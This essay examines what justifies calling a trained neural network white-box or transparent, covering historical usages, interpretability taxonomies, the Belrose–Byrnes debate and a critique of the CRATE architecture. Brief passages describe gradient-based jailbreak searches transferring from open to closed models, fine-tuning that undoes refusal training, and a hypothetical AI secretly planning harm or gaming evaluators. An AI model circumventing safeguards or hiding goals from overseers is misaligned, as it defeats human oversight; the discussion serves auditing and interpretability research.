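# What justifies calling a trained neural network transparent or white-box

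## What "white-box" and "transparent" have meant

In machine learning, a model is transparent if people can come to know how it works, and "white-box" is a more technical term for much the same quality. The opposite is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. Neural networks are the standard example of a black box, yet researchers and companies call some of them white-box, transparent or interpretable by design. Some do so because they have published the numbers inside the network, others because they have derived its layers from a mathematical principle or can name some of its parts. Much of the disagreement over whether such reasons justify the label arises because the words had several technical meanings before anyone applied them to neural networks.

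### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. An image enters as pixel values, a sentence as numerical codes for words, and the calculation runs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Take a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and constant 0.3. The sum is 0.3. A common choice of function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit's output is also 0.3. For a whole layer at once the rule is

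$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the list of constants and $f$ the fixed function. The result $h$ becomes the input to the next layer. The numbers in $h$ are called activations, and they change with every input. The numbers in $W$ and $b$ stay the same once training is over; together they are the trained weights.

Designers choose a network's architecture, which includes the number and size of its layers, the function $f$ and the connections, but they do not choose the trained weights. The weights usually start as random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical work on interpretability,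 Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out that the creators of an older, rule-based program fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a learning system specify only how it learns to make them.

A person can therefore know an architecture completely and know very little about what a particular network has learned to do with it. Beisbart and Räz point out that even scientists who know every parameter of a network may not understand its dynamics, because so many units interact that it is hard to match their activity to features people recognise in the data.

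Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. For each token, the attention step computes a set of numbers that add up to one, called attention weights, and uses them to mix in information from other tokens. The feed-forward step then applies a small network of the kind described above to each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each text using trained weights that do not change.

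### Circuits, curves, code and attackers

Electronic engineers were already describing black boxes when cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, took up the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Building the Black Box*, the historian Elizabeth Petrick traces how they developed the concept from a scheme of inputs and outputs to "white boxes" that might replicate black ones.

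The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1961) defined "black box" and "white box" in a footnote to the preface of the second edition of *Cybernetics*, after warning that they were "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage". His black box is apparatus, such as a circuit with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on the voltage entering it. The person studying it need not know anything about the structure that performs the operation. A white box is a similar circuit whose builders followed a definite structural plan to secure a relation between input and output that they had chosen beforehand.

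Wiener wanted white boxes in order to imitate black ones. The method is to feed the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes, each of which computes one term of a mathematical series. If $y$ is the output of the black box and $w_k$ the output of white box number $k$, then the weight that this white box should have in the imitation is the average of their product over time,

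$$c_k = \overline{y \, w_k},$$

and the weighted sum of all the white boxes approximates the behaviour of the black one. With suitable feedback each white box can even adjust itself to its own coefficient. The finished assembly does the same job as the black box, although, as Wiener remarks, its internal structure "may be vastly different". Matching a system's behaviour with parts one understands is thus no proof that the system has those parts. It is also worth noticing that a trained neural network meets only half of Wiener's definition of a white box. Its designers follow a structural plan, but they do not fix the relation between input and output beforehand. Training on examples does that.

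Engineers who model physical systems kept the idea of a plan but took the plan from physics. *Perspectives on System Identification*, by the control theorist Lennart Ljung, arranges models on a palette from white to black. Engineers build a white model by writing down all the known physical relations between the relevant variables. An off-white model has the same form but contains some constants that they must estimate from measurements. In a darker model, of water warming over an immersion heater, the engineer uses a little school physics, feeding in the square of the voltage because power drives the temperature, and leaves the rest to curve-fitting. Models at the black end are flexible functions, including neural networks, that engineers simply fit to data. A model's colour depends on where the model came from, regardless of whether anyone can follow it.

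That separation has since caused confusion. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, observe that as machine learning spread, the distinction between white and black shifted from where a model's knowledge comes from to whether the model can be explained. Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to its extension, is white in both senses, and a deep neural network is black in both, but some models are white in only one. A finite element simulation comes from physical principles but may be too complicated for a person to follow. An algorithm fits a decision tree to data, but the tree sorts cases by a sequence of simple questions, so a person can read how it decides. Calling either one simply "white-box" leaves unclear which sense is meant. Boos and colleagues propose calling the simulation "human-grey" and the tree "data-grey".

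In software testing, "white-box" describes what the tester knows. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines white-box testing as testing in which people choose the test cases using knowledge of the item's internal structure. They can then aim to run a given proportion of the program's statements, branches or paths. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists clear box, glass box and transparent box testing as synonyms. The same program can undergo both white-box and black-box tests, because the terms describe the testing method rather than the program.

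Security research on machine learning uses the word similarly, but for an attacker rather than a tester. NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and may only be able to send queries and receive answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when an attacker has the model and its parameters but not the training data. By this strict definition, a person who downloads an open-weight model whose training data remain secret has grey-box access, though many researchers would loosely call it white-box. In both the strict and loose senses, the term refers to access. An attacker with the weights can compute exactly how the output responds to a small change in the input, and can exploit this without understanding why the network responds as it does.

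### Transparency in machine learning

When machine learning researchers began to ask for models that people could understand, they inherited all of these associations and added more. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word. He separated the ideas behind it into two main groups: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives further information about a model after training.

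Transparency then has three levels in Lipton's scheme, according to what it is that people understand:

- Simulatability concerns the entire model. In the strictest sense, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or only to the length of the calculation for one input. The two can differ greatly: a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case passes through a dozen.
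- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as when a node of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must be meaningful too, so a model that works on anonymous or heavily engineered features fails.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has yet seen. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning.

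A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model trained on obscure features still has a well-behaved training procedure, but it is not decomposable. This is one reason Lipton doubted that simple types of model are always more interpretable.

Later authors adopted the vocabulary but changed its meaning. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a long survey of the field, keep the three terms but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. They also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output. That is a property of the finished model, whereas Lipton meant a property of the training. The nesting is hard to accept on Lipton's definitions, because a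 person could work through a tiny network by hand with no idea what any of its inputs or units stand for. Such a network would be simulatable without being decomposable. So even a reader who knows the technical term cannot be sure what it means in a given paper.

In a post-hoc explanation, for example, a second model may produce a sentence of justification, a saliency map may mark the pixels that would most affect the output if changed, or the system may present similar cases from its training data, much as a doctor cites earlier patients. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since people explain their decisions without revealing how their brains work, and may decide by one process and explain by another. Some analyses that researchers carry out after training, however, try to establish what the parameters themselves do, and Lipton counts that aim under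 transparency.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation made after the fact can be convincing and wrong. In Lipton's example, admissions officials attribute their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Researchers in the field distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's actual calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation.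 If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place, which they consider possibly the worst case.

An explanation can help people without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented example. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Human ratings don't test faithfulness either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. When a model's makers describe it as inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim that still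 needs testing. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so will deviate from the model on some inputs. They would therefore rather measure degrees of faithfulness than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares the two for explanations that language models write of their own answers. It measures faithfulness by activation patching, which replaces activations inside the model and records the effect, and uses another language model, GPT-4o, to judge plausibility. The two scores correlate positively on both test sets, and larger models tend to do better on both measures, though the paper urges caution because the sample is small. Such a correlation is some evidence about which models explain themselves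 better overall, but it doesn't assure someone judging a particular explanation that it is faithful.

### Five standards

Five standards for calling a trained network white-box or transparent grew out of these uses. Open access comes from testing and security, and derived design comes from engineering. Having readable parts and being simple enough for a person to work through correspond closely to Lipton's decomposability and simulatability. The fifth standard requires causal tests because explanations may be unfaithful. Lipton's algorithmic transparency matters little here because the claims are about trained networks, not the training procedure.

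- By the standard of open access, a network is transparent when outsiders can obtain its trained weights, and the evidence is that the files are there to download, inspect and run.
- Derived design requires that the designers obtained the architecture from a stated mathematical objective, and it takes the derivation as its chief evidence, as in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), which describes the transformer CRATE as "fully white-box".
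- A network has readable parts when a person can state what its components mean, and the evidence is the match between a component and its label, which may be a named concept, a typical example or a simple function.
- A causally tested explanation must correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene, that is, deliberately change an input or an activation, and the evidence is the outcome of those experiments.
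- A model is workable by a person when someone can get from the input to the output in reasonable time, and the evidence is that people actually manage it.

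## The view that open weights are enough

The least demanding standard counts a network as white-box if someone can read and change every number in it, even if nobody understands the numbers. By this standard, a network is white-box to its developers, and publishing the trained weights makes it white-box to anyone else with a large enough computer. The case for the standard is that people can do a great deal with a network before they understand it.

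Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argued against a moratorium on AI research and called neural networks white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, contrasted them with human brains. Scanners detect only coarse traces of brain activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Parents and teachers therefore have to influence children from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

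### What people can do with the weights

The most important thing the weights make possible is the exact calculation of gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Take again the unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and constant 0.3, whose output was 0.3. Suppose the desired output is 1 and the error is the square of the difference, which is 0.49. While the unit's sum is positive, the gradient for weight $w_i$ is

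$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = 2(h - t)\,x_i$$

where $h$ is the output, $t$ the desired output and $x_i$ the input that the weight multiplies. This gives −2.8 for the first weight and −1.4 for the second, and the constant also gets −1.4. Subtracting a twentieth of each gradient changes the weights to 0.64 and −0.93 and the constant to 0.37. The output is now 0.72, and the error has fallen to about 0.08. An algorithm called backpropagation does the same calculation efficiently for billions of weights at once, on any criterion that people can express as a suitable formula.

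Someone with the weights can also stop the calculation partway, overwrite an activation and let the rest run, and they can repeat any run. Belrose and Quintin Pope emphasized this repeatability in a later essay, "AI is easy to control". They argued that researchers can reset an AI's memories before each experiment, so that it cannot adapt to them as a human subject would (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this would not hold for a system that keeps learning as it works, because its weights would change between experiments. Belrose replied that researchers could include the learning in the experiment and roll the system back to an earlier state.

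### Why auditors want more than queries

Access is most clearly useful in auditing, where outsiders examine an AI system for risks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could do little more than send queries and read the answers. They define white-box access as access to all weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). They put training data, code and documentation in a separate category, outside-the-box access. Their definition of white-box access is therefore looser than NIST's, which also requires the training data.

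With the weights, an auditor can search for failures as a white-box attacker would. For an image, the auditor calculates the gradient for each pixel, rather than each weight, and alters the pixels accordingly. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate this gradient from many queries. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount, but gradients still help to pick promising substitutions. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model, then finding that the same prompts worked on the closed ones.

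Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore check whether it still has an ability when queries alone produce only refusals.

Queries are also a poor way to show that a fault is absent, because an auditor can try only a finite number of them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be pandering to its users' politics. However many even-handed answers it gives, it might still give a biased one. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier,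 since a weak one might miss information that the model uses.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries show how the system behaves in practice, work regardless of its internals, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which is compatible with this view because an auditor with the weights can also send queries. White-box access doesn't require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

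### A billion unlabelled parameters

Besides claiming access, Belrose wrote that people can analyse and manipulate networks however they want at essentially no cost. Byrnes objected on 16 September 2023, in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a trained model is like "a computer program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no ...". Byrnes added that someone walking past a dumpster with a suitcase of money in it could take the money at almost no cost, but only if they knew it was there. Researchers who try to work out a network's mechanisms spend months on each project.

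Belrose answered the next day that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network costs essentially nothing, and that this is sufficient to align the model well enough, meaning that it does what people intend. In this view, interpretability research, including Belrose's own, was "icing on the cake".

Byrnes replied that, in that case, a network is a black box with a second output channel, for gradients. A software engineer who receives a terabyte of compiled code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read, can look at every bit and follow the execution step by step. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call the code closer to a black box. Belrose thought it was still white-box "in a minimal sense", but said that a network is much easier to turn into something else, because gradients show how to adjust it. Byrnes considered this a different property, since a box with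 lots of knobs on the outside is still a black box, and a simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted even though Byrnes could explain how it works in 30 seconds.

Byrnes is right about this. The gradients in the example above improved the unit without anyone knowing what its inputs stood for, so being able to improve a network is not evidence of understanding it. Belrose's answer about control may be a good one for people who worry that AI systems will be uncontrollable, but it doesn't address the objection about understanding.

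Even as an argument about control, it goes further than access to the weights can justify. Belrose described an AI's thoughts as "transparent" to gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts weights in this way, and argued that if the AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would detect the plan and almost surely make it less likely. But a gradient reflects only how the weights affect the chosen criterion on the examples in use. If the unit's sum had been negative, its output and gradients would have been zero, so that example would not have changed its weights, whatever the unit might do on other inputs. Belrose also argued that gradient descent strongly favours simple solutions and that a murder plot does not help performance. That may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about training, and being able to read and write the weights does not establish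 it. Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's later post, agreed that white-box access is an advantage but worried that the criterion itself would be wrong, since training might reward outputs that merely look good to human evaluators.

By December 2023 Byrnes was tired of the argument and asked everyone to stop using the words "black box" and "white box". Byrnes hoped both sides could agree that people can view every weight and activation of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which they cannot do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes also hoped they could agree that if a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it did not output "banana". The designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could explain the fault far sooner. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought researchers might well have the tools to answer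 such questions within a decade. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* takes a middle view. It argues that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that there is a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what goes on inside, which interpretability research has been slow to close.

### The microprocessor experiment

How far complete access takes researchers towards understanding is partly an empirical question. It is hard to study on a brain or a neural network because nobody has the right answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore chose a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon of several chips and reconstructed the wiring of the processor's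 3,510 transistors (excluding about a thousand that only hold voltages up). A simulation built from this wiring could run old video games. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and could change anything they liked.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data cover only the first ten seconds after each one started.

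To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. Disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor in the last group helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the group contained Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

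Other standard methods also turned up patterns that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
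| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another's | Registers (small stores of data) influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall not the reverse | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

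The methods did not recover the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, which is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, stores the result and repeats the cycle. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure but fall well short of a satisfying understanding, and that more data of the same kind would not have helped.

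They were careful about how far to generalise, because brains differ from processors in many ways and they had used classic methods. They also thought that better experiments would have revealed more. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and a researcher who already suspected that it contained adders could have looked for them. The same caution applies to neural networks, which people can probe with gradients as well as lesions. The experiment does show, however, that complete access and unlimited data are not sufficient for understanding, even on a chip far smaller than any modern language model. Access was still useful, because without the wiring diagram they could not have simulated the chip or run the experiments.

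### What access justifies

A defender of open weights could reply that the 6502 was already understandable and researchers lacked the right method. In the forum exchange, Rafael Harth similarly argued that networks are literally transparent because everything is visible, and the only difficulty is working out what it means. But if visibility is enough, then every compiled program is transparent to anyone who has the file, even a program its author deliberately scrambled. The label would also apply to every network whose weights someone holds, so a buyer or regulator couldn't use it to judge whether one network is easier to understand than another.

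Open weights justify the more modest claim that other people can test and modify this particular network and repeat one another's experiments on it. Every stricter standard depends on someone having that access. Researchers need it to check whether trained layers behave as a derivation predicts, to check whether a part does what its label describes, to intervene on the network's internals, and to follow its arithmetic by hand.

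Even this claim covers only what the developer has released. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material in them. Someone who downloads only a model's weights cannot examine its training data this way.

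## The view that a mathematical derivation is enough

Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong and the University of California, Berkeley, leads a group that calls its networks white-box because of how it designs them. The group starts with a formula for what a network should achieve and derives from it what each layer should do. Its best-known network is CRATE (Coding RAte reduction TransformEr), which resembles a transformer. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* describes CRATE as "mathematically fully interpretable". In a longer version of the paper, the group calls a network white-box if people understand the motivation and structure of each layer as an approximate improvement of some desired objective.

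Ordinary transformers fail this test. Engineers developed them largely by trial and error, and researchers still disagree about what the attention step is for. Ma's group can state a purpose for every operation in CRATE, measure layer by layer whether the operation achieves it, and replace the operation with a better one that serves the same purpose. CRATE is close to what control engineers call a white model, whose form comes from known principles, except that its principle is about information rather than physics.

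### ReduNet, the forerunner

CRATE grew out of an earlier network called ReduNet. Both use a technique called unrolling. An optimisation algorithm improves some quantity in small steps, and unrolling turns each step into a layer of a network. Unlike a training step, an unrolled step changes the activations but not the weights.

ReduNet takes the derivation unusually far. The group calculates each layer's weights from the training data by a formula, then passes the data through that layer and calculates the next one, without backpropagation. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, the textbook that is the group's latest full statement of the theory, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) show that the method can also explain convolution, an operation that applies the same small filter at every position. Engineers had introduced convolutions into image networks by choice,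 but the calculated weights take this form automatically if shifted copies of a signal must all count as the same thing. In one test, the group built a 40-layer ReduNet from only 100 images of handwritten digits, and the network sent the ten digits, along with rotated copies of them, into ten nearly perpendicular regions of the space of activations.

ReduNet was impractical, however. Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, the calculated steps may be so ineffective that a network needs thousands of them, and ReduNet has not performed competitively on large real-world tasks. The group therefore kept the derivation of the layers in CRATE but went back to learning the weights by backpropagation.

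### What CRATE should achieve

CRATE cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of $d$ numbers. The table $Z$ has one column for each of the $N$ tokens. To measure how compact the tokens are, the group uses the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to record them to within a precision $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\right)$$

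Here $Z^\top$ is $Z$ with its rows and columns exchanged, $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\det$ is the determinant. For any set of tokens, there are perpendicular directions for which the rate is a sum of terms $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+t)$, one per direction, where $t$ measures how much the tokens extend in that direction.

If $\epsilon = 1$ and two tokens are both $(1, 0)$, then $t$ is 2 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the rate is about 0.55. If the tokens are instead $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $t$ is 1 in both directions, and the rate rises to about 0.69 because tokens that differ take more information to record.

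The group wants the tokens to fall into $K$ groups, each lying in its own subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space (such as a line or plane within three-dimensional space). The columns of a table $U_k$ are $p$ perpendicular directions that span subspace number $k$, and $U_k^\top Z$ gives the position of every token within it. The cost of recording the tokens one subspace at a time is

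$$R^c(Z; U) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\right)$$

If the two subspaces in the example are the two axes, $R^c$ is about 0.35 for the identical tokens and about 0.41 for the different ones. The difference $R - R^c$ is 0.20 for the identical tokens and 0.29 for the different ones, so the measure is higher for tokens that spread out over different subspaces.

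Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together by 45 degrees would leave this saving unchanged, but the two tokens would then contain four nonzero numbers instead of two. The group prefers tokens with few nonzero numbers, which it calls sparse, and therefore subtracts a penalty. The full objective is to maximise the sparse rate reduction,

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert Z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $Z$ and $\lambda$ sets how much each of them counts. A good set of tokens is spread out as a whole, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

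### The compression step

Each layer of CRATE tries to improve this objective in two steps. The compression step lowers $R^c$ by moving the tokens a little way against its gradient:

$$Z' = Z - \kappa\,\nabla R^c(Z; U)$$

where $\kappa$ is the size of the step. Let $A_k = (U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)$ be the table of similarities between tokens within subspace $k$. With the precision that Buchanan and colleagues give as the practical choice, $\epsilon^2 = p/N$, the exact gradient is

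$$\nabla R^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top Z\,(I + A_k)^{-1}$$

The group then makes three simplifications. The first replaces $(I + A_k)^{-1}$ with $I - A_k$, because inverting a matrix for every subspace is slow. This is accurate only when the similarities are small. With a single number in place of the matrix, $1/(1+0.1)$ is 0.91 and $1 - 0.1$ is 0.90, but $1/(1+2)$ is 0.33 and $1 - 2$ is −1.

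Next, the group replaces the similarities $A_k$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(A_k)$, a function that turns each column of scores into positive weights adding up to one. The intention is that each token should draw mainly on other tokens in the same subspace. Buchanan and colleagues give a practical reason too: as the number of tokens grows, the similarities can grow without limit even if every token has a fixed length, and the approximation by $I - A_k$ gets steadily worse. Finally, the group assumes that the subspaces together fill the whole space. The result is

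$$Z' \approx (1 - \kappa)\,Z + \kappa\,M(Z), \qquad M(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(A_k)$$

The operation $M$ is a form of attention. The softmax produces the attention weights, and each subspace corresponds to one attention head (one of several attention calculations that a transformer runs in parallel). An ordinary transformer learns separate matrices for comparing tokens and for deciding what to pass between them, whereas CRATE uses $U_k^\top$ for both.

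This is an impressive result, because nobody put attention into the objective. There is one more change, though. In the layer that the group actually defines, the compression step is

$$Z' = Z + M(Z)$$

and the factor $1 - \kappa$ has disappeared.

### The sparsity step

The layer still has to keep the tokens spread out overall and make them sparse. Raising $R(Z)$ directly would require another slow inversion. The group instead introduces a dictionary $D$, a table of $d$ nearly perpendicular patterns, and looks for sparse tokens that reproduce the compressed ones when multiplied by $D$. Multiplying by such a table barely changes the coding rate, so the group can concentrate on sparsity and expect the spread to look after itself. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem gives

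$$Z'' = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(Z' + \eta D^\top (Z' - DZ') - \eta\lambda\right)$$

The difference $Z' - DZ'$ is the error that would remain if the tokens stayed unchanged. The step moves the tokens to reduce this error, subtracts a small constant $\eta\lambda$ from every number, and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It replaces a transformer's feed-forward step.

In an appendix to *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, the group acknowledges that this half of the derivation is looser, calling the connection between the objective and the dictionary problem heuristic. It then derives a similar step more rigorously for the special case in which all the tokens are perpendicular to one another. The group expects this condition to hold when training starts, because the weights are random then.

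### What training supplies

The derivation gives the form of a layer but none of the numbers in $U$ and $D$. Each layer of CRATE has its own set of subspaces and its own dictionary, all learned by backpropagation. CRATE-Base, a medium-sized version, has about 22.8 million learned numbers. When the group trains CRATE to classify images, it adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors, as with any other image classifier, rather than to improve the sparse rate reduction. It expects the layers to compress the tokens because of their form.

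The resulting networks work fairly well. The group trained them first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on smaller collections. The table compares CRATE-Base with an ordinary vision transformer (a transformer for images), which has 22.1 million parameters, almost the same number as CRATE-Base.

| Images | CRATE-Base, % correct | Ordinary vision transformer, % correct |
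|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Oxford Flowers | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.3 | 88.6 |

The comparison is less favourable at other sizes. The largest CRATE in the paper, with 77.6 million parameters, classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly fewer than an ordinary transformer with 5.7 million parameters. The group has since improved its designs, and Buchanan and colleagues list a 39-million-parameter CRATE at 79.5%. For text, they acknowledge that CRATE still performs worse than a GPT-2 model of similar size. These results show that a network can follow a derivation fairly closely without becoming useless, which had been in doubt after ReduNet, but they don't show how well anyone understands the trained network.

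The best results also come from a network that departs from the derivation. After mixing the tokens within each subspace, the derived step uses the same directions $U$ to put the results back into the full space. The working version of CRATE instead uses a separate table $W$, whose entries training can set to any values. The group describes the change as simplifying the implementation, but when it restored the derived table, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.3%.

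### A step in the wrong direction

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* that the compression step, taken alone, does the opposite of compressing.

The reason is easiest to see with one direction, where the coding rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+t)$. Its slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{1+t}$, and the group's replacement for the inverse turns this into

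$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{t}{2}$$

At $t = 0.5$, the true slope is about 0.33. The approximate slope is 0.25, the sum of 0.5 from the first term and −0.25 from the second. This approximation does little harm, because both slopes are positive and a step downhill makes $t$ smaller. But removing the factor $1 - \kappa$ from the layer also removes the first term, which leaves a slope of −0.25, so a step downhill makes $t$ larger. With a step size of 0.3, following the true slope would lower $t$ from 0.5 to 0.4 and the rate from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas following the remaining term raises $t$ to 0.575 and the rate to 0.23.

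Hu and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They passed 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each through 12 compression steps with six random subspaces per layer, leaving out the sparsity steps. The rate $R^c$ rose at every step. When they used the exact gradient instead, the rate fell, as it should. The rate still rose when they put the missing term back but kept the approximate inverse. The one-variable case suggests why, since $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)$ is negative whenever $t$ is greater than 1.

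CRATE can be partly defended because its working network contains layer normalisation, which rescales each token before the next operation. If $\kappa$ is one half, the derived step is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Z + M(Z))$, exactly half the step that CRATE uses, and the rescaling would remove this factor of two. Hu and colleagues applied the formula without rescaling, so some of the increase they saw may come from the tokens getting bigger. Their simulation shows that the published formula doesn't lower the quantity it was derived to lower, but finding out whether a complete, trained CRATE compresses its tokens requires measurements on trained networks.

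Hu and colleagues also trained small CRATEs on CIFAR-10 from scratch, changing only how the attention result returns to the tokens:

| Version of the compression step | CIFAR-10, % correct |
|---|---|
| Derived table $U$ | 76.87 |
| Derived table $U$, but subtracting $M(Z)$ instead of adding it | 81.52 |
| Fixed table of random numbers | 80.73 |
| No change of direction (the identity table) | 83.18 |
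| $U$ with its rows and columns exchanged | 85.49 |
| Free learned table $W$, as in the working CRATE | 86.67 |

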